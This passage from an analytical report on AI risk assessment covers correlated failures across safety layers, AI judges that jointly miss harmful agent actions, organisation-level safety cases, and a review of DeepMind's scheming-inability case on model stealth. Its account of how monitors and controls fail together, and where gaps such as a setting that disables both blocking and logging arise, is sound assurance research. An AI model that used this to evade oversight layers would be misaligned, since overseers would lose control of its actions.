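or 0.1%. Now suppose that 2% of attempts defeat all three layers for a shared reason, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Each layer then misses another 8 attempts out of the remaining 98. If the layers are independent on those 98, the share that gets through is

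0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205

About 2.05% of attempts now succeed, roughly twenty times as many as before. Testing one layer at a time would give the same 10% in both cases.

In this example, the shared weakness causes a fifth of each layer's failures. Reliability engineers call that share the beta factor, and it limits how much extra layers can help. A fourth layer with the same miss rate and weakness would only reduce the combined miss rate from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the shared weakness would reduce it to about 1.07%, even if each of the three layers still missed 10% overall.

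*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten would fail a tenth of the time, just as often as a single technique.

Real layers can fall anywhere in between. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The rules and one judge both missed 1.3% of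 the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. Nobody in the study adapted their attacks to the checks, so a determined attacker would probably get more actions past them.

One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer instead of deciding. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these referrals as catches or misses, and the study had no data on what human reviewers would have done. At an AI company, the right way to count referrals depends on whether anyone reads the review queue, so even scoring a classifier can require evidence about the platform.

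### Shared causes of failure

Testing the layers together can reveal some shared weaknesses. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), developers test controls separately to find weak components, and together to see how the whole system behaves in realistic conditions. In the three-layer example, about six of 300 independent attempts would succeed if the shared weakness existed, and most likely none would if it didn't.

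A joint test of several layers covers only the attacks that the testers try and the settings in force that day. Suppose one team sets the refusal target, the classifier threshold and the account-alert threshold. After customers complain about false alarms, the team loosens all three in the days before a launch. An assessor could discover this from the dates and approvals, and interviews would show whether anyone felt able to object. A test after the launch could measure the damage, but it wouldn't show that the next deadline is likely to have the same effect.

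Other shared causes are also easier to find in an organisation than in its products. If every team works from the same threat model, an attack missing from that model may get past every layer. One manager may be able to waive several controls at once. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single setting turned off both blocking and logging. Dung and Mai, who study techniques for making models safe, include unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety among the conditions that can undermine many techniques together.

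A company may also use closely related AI models to write, defend and test its software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a flaw those models tend to miss can then pass all three stages. It cites an experiment in which five AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, and the ways the versions failed overlapped substantially.

### An organisation-level safety case

Minutes and interviews have no miss rate, so an assessor can't include them in a calculation that multiplies miss rates. A safety case can combine them with test results because it is an argument rather than a formula. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that existing examples for AI tend to cover one problem at a time, such as misuse safeguards. Brundage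 and colleagues call for research towards an "organizational safety and security case" that would cover a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance.

An imaginary company that sells a coding assistant could use one. It accepts that its model is capable of helping with cyberattacks, so it can't rely on an inability argument. Its top claim is that, until 30 June, its AI systems will not substantially increase the number of businesses that criminals with modest skills can break into. Six sub-claims support this:

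| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards: few harmful requests get useful answers | Red-team test of refusals and classifiers together | Criminals are no better at jailbreaks than the red team | Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or a filter setting moves outside the tested range |
| Platform: most abusive networks lose access within three days | Undisclosed test accounts; re-judged cases | Real networks resemble the test networks | The platform misses half the test networks in any month |
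| Security: criminals can't steal the weights | Penetration test; limits on outgoing traffic | The thieves don't have a government's resources | Someone breaks in, or the weights move to a new data centre |
| Coverage: these controls operate wherever the model runs | Computing and billing records, compared with the list of products | The records are complete | An unlisted deployment turns up |
| Governance: nobody with a launch target can waive a control | Three releases traced through the records | Those releases are typical | A manager grants an exception outside the rules |
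| Culture: staff report the problems they notice | Interviews; staff reports compared with automated alerts | Staff trust the interviewers | The share of known problems that staff report falls sharply |

The company needs all six claims. Someone who steals the weights can ignore the safeguards and the platform, and an unlisted deployment may have neither. The governance and culture claims give reasons to expect that the barriers will stay in place between tests and that the company hasn't hidden unfavourable evidence, but they don't describe further barriers to an attacker.

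Reviewers then look for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For example, a contractor might run the model on its own servers, and that use wouldn't appear in the company's billing records. The company would have to resolve that doubt or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes three counter-cases, which are structured arguments by the reviewers that the safety case did not justify deployment. In one, they argued that product tests alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, a company also has to provide assurance about its processes and its organisation.

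### How governance evidence changes the weight of a test

Suppose a company reports that its new classifier passed a test that good classifiers pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%. An assessor who initially thinks the classifier is equally likely to be good or bad should now be about 82% confident that it is good.

The assessor then learns that the team runs the test five times and reports a pass if any run succeeds. If the runs are independent, a bad classifier has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), while a good one is almost certain to. A reported pass now justifies only about 60% confidence that the classifier is good. If the assessor finds in the logs that the other four runs failed, that chance drops to about one in 900.

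Governance evidence can also make a result more convincing. The assessor should give more weight to a pass if the team wrote down its test plan in advance, the evaluators had no launch target, and the board received every result. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to find out how a company produces its documents and what incentives the people writing them had. But a failed test is still a failure however good the governance is, and good governance is little evidence of whether an untested filter works.

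### When a conclusion expires

If changes happen at random times, a yearly check finds them six months late on average, and a daily check 12 hours late. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters could have fallen entirely between two annual audits. Software can check settings continuously with little effort, so there is no good reason to check them less often.

Yang ran into the same problem while collecting data. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered with a different model version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered each call.

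Releases, training runs and incidents need a review when they happen, because a company makes new decisions then and may bypass old controls. One event can affect several layers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an incident during cyber testing led OpenAI to change its containment, training plans and safety rules.

Governance and culture usually change more slowly, and they take much longer to assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing them once or twice a year. A weekly culture survey would annoy staff and mostly measure noise. But some events should prompt an earlier review, such as the dismissal of safety staff or a reorganisation that puts evaluators under the head of product.

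Nobody should rely on a lapsed conclusion until someone has checked it again, but a lapse doesn't necessarily mean the company is unsafe. AI companies change their systems constantly, so assessors could overreact by reassessing too often. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. The company and its auditor can settle part of this in advance, for example by agreeing how far a threshold may move without a retest.

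A safety case can also become invalid because the company improves its products. DeepMind's case relied partly on its model having little situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The external reviewers pointed out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer was working towards an ability that would undermine its own argument. They recommended that the case specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

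### A grade, a profile or a decision

Consider two imaginary companies, with scores out of 100:

| Layer | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 80 | 95 |
| Platform-level controls | 80 | 95 |
| Security | 80 | 20 |
| Governance | 80 | 95 |
| Culture | 80 | 95 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

A single grade makes the companies look equally safe, even though company B's safeguards score of 95 means little if a thief can steal its weights. Any such average, including the AI Safety Index's average across domains, lets strength in one area hide weakness in another.

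A profile that lists each layer's score would show company B's poor security. It could still hide a shared cause of failure, since company A's scores of 80 might all depend on one overworked team. Readers would also have to decide how much each weakness matters.

A board or a regulator can act directly on a pass/fail result. If the rule requires at least 60 on every layer, company A passes and company B fails. But a company that scores 61 on every layer gets the same result as one that scores 99, and the rule gives neither any further reason to improve.

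The most useful report would give a profile of the layers, name any shared causes, and then give a pass/fail decision for a particular use and period. It should also state how strong the evidence is for each layer, as the AI Assurance Levels do for whole audits. A security score of 80 after a three-day review shouldn't look the same as an 80 after a year's work. An overall average adds little and may mislead people who read nothing else.

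### Subjective judgements and gaming

Two competent assessors could disagree about how much a worrying interview should count against a good red-team result. The DeepMind reviewers had similar difficulty even with test results alone. Two of them tried to weigh the evidence formally by estimating how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

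The reviewers instead used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less stealthy than the most skilled humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would be less stealthy in real use. Readers may disagree with those labels, but they can see that the main doubt is whether the tests reflect real use, which researchers can investigate.

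The judgement is no less subjective when it is left unwritten. Managers combine the same kinds of evidence whenever they approve a release, usually without showing how. Written judgements can also be checked for consistency. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Disagreement would be a reason to trust any one auditor's conclusion less. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because auditors with the same training may share blind spots.

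Gaming is a more serious problem. Companies will learn which results earn a pass and may work on those instead of safety, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals of audits stable while changing the methods, and letting auditors widen their inquiry when they find something. Combining sources of evidence also makes gaming harder, as long as the company doesn't choose which ones the auditor gets.

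### Attempts in 2026

Several assessments in 2026 combined evidence from more than one layer. Anthropic's risk reports did this for all its models, and the gap on its contractor platforms changed one of the reports' ratings. METR's study of four companies did this for a single threat, AI agents running without permission.

There is still little agreement on method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and it leaves out monitoring, review and reporting to keep its scope manageable. The Frontier Model Forum report describes early work on turning safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk, but excludes risk governance and safety culture.

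OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September, contain several parts of an organisation-level safety case, although they apply to training runs rather than the whole company. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that each case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Auditors should get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause every affected run.

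Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run, so an executive who wants to continue can't overrule one who doesn't. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. All the listed reviewers work for OpenAI, though, so they could face the same deadline.
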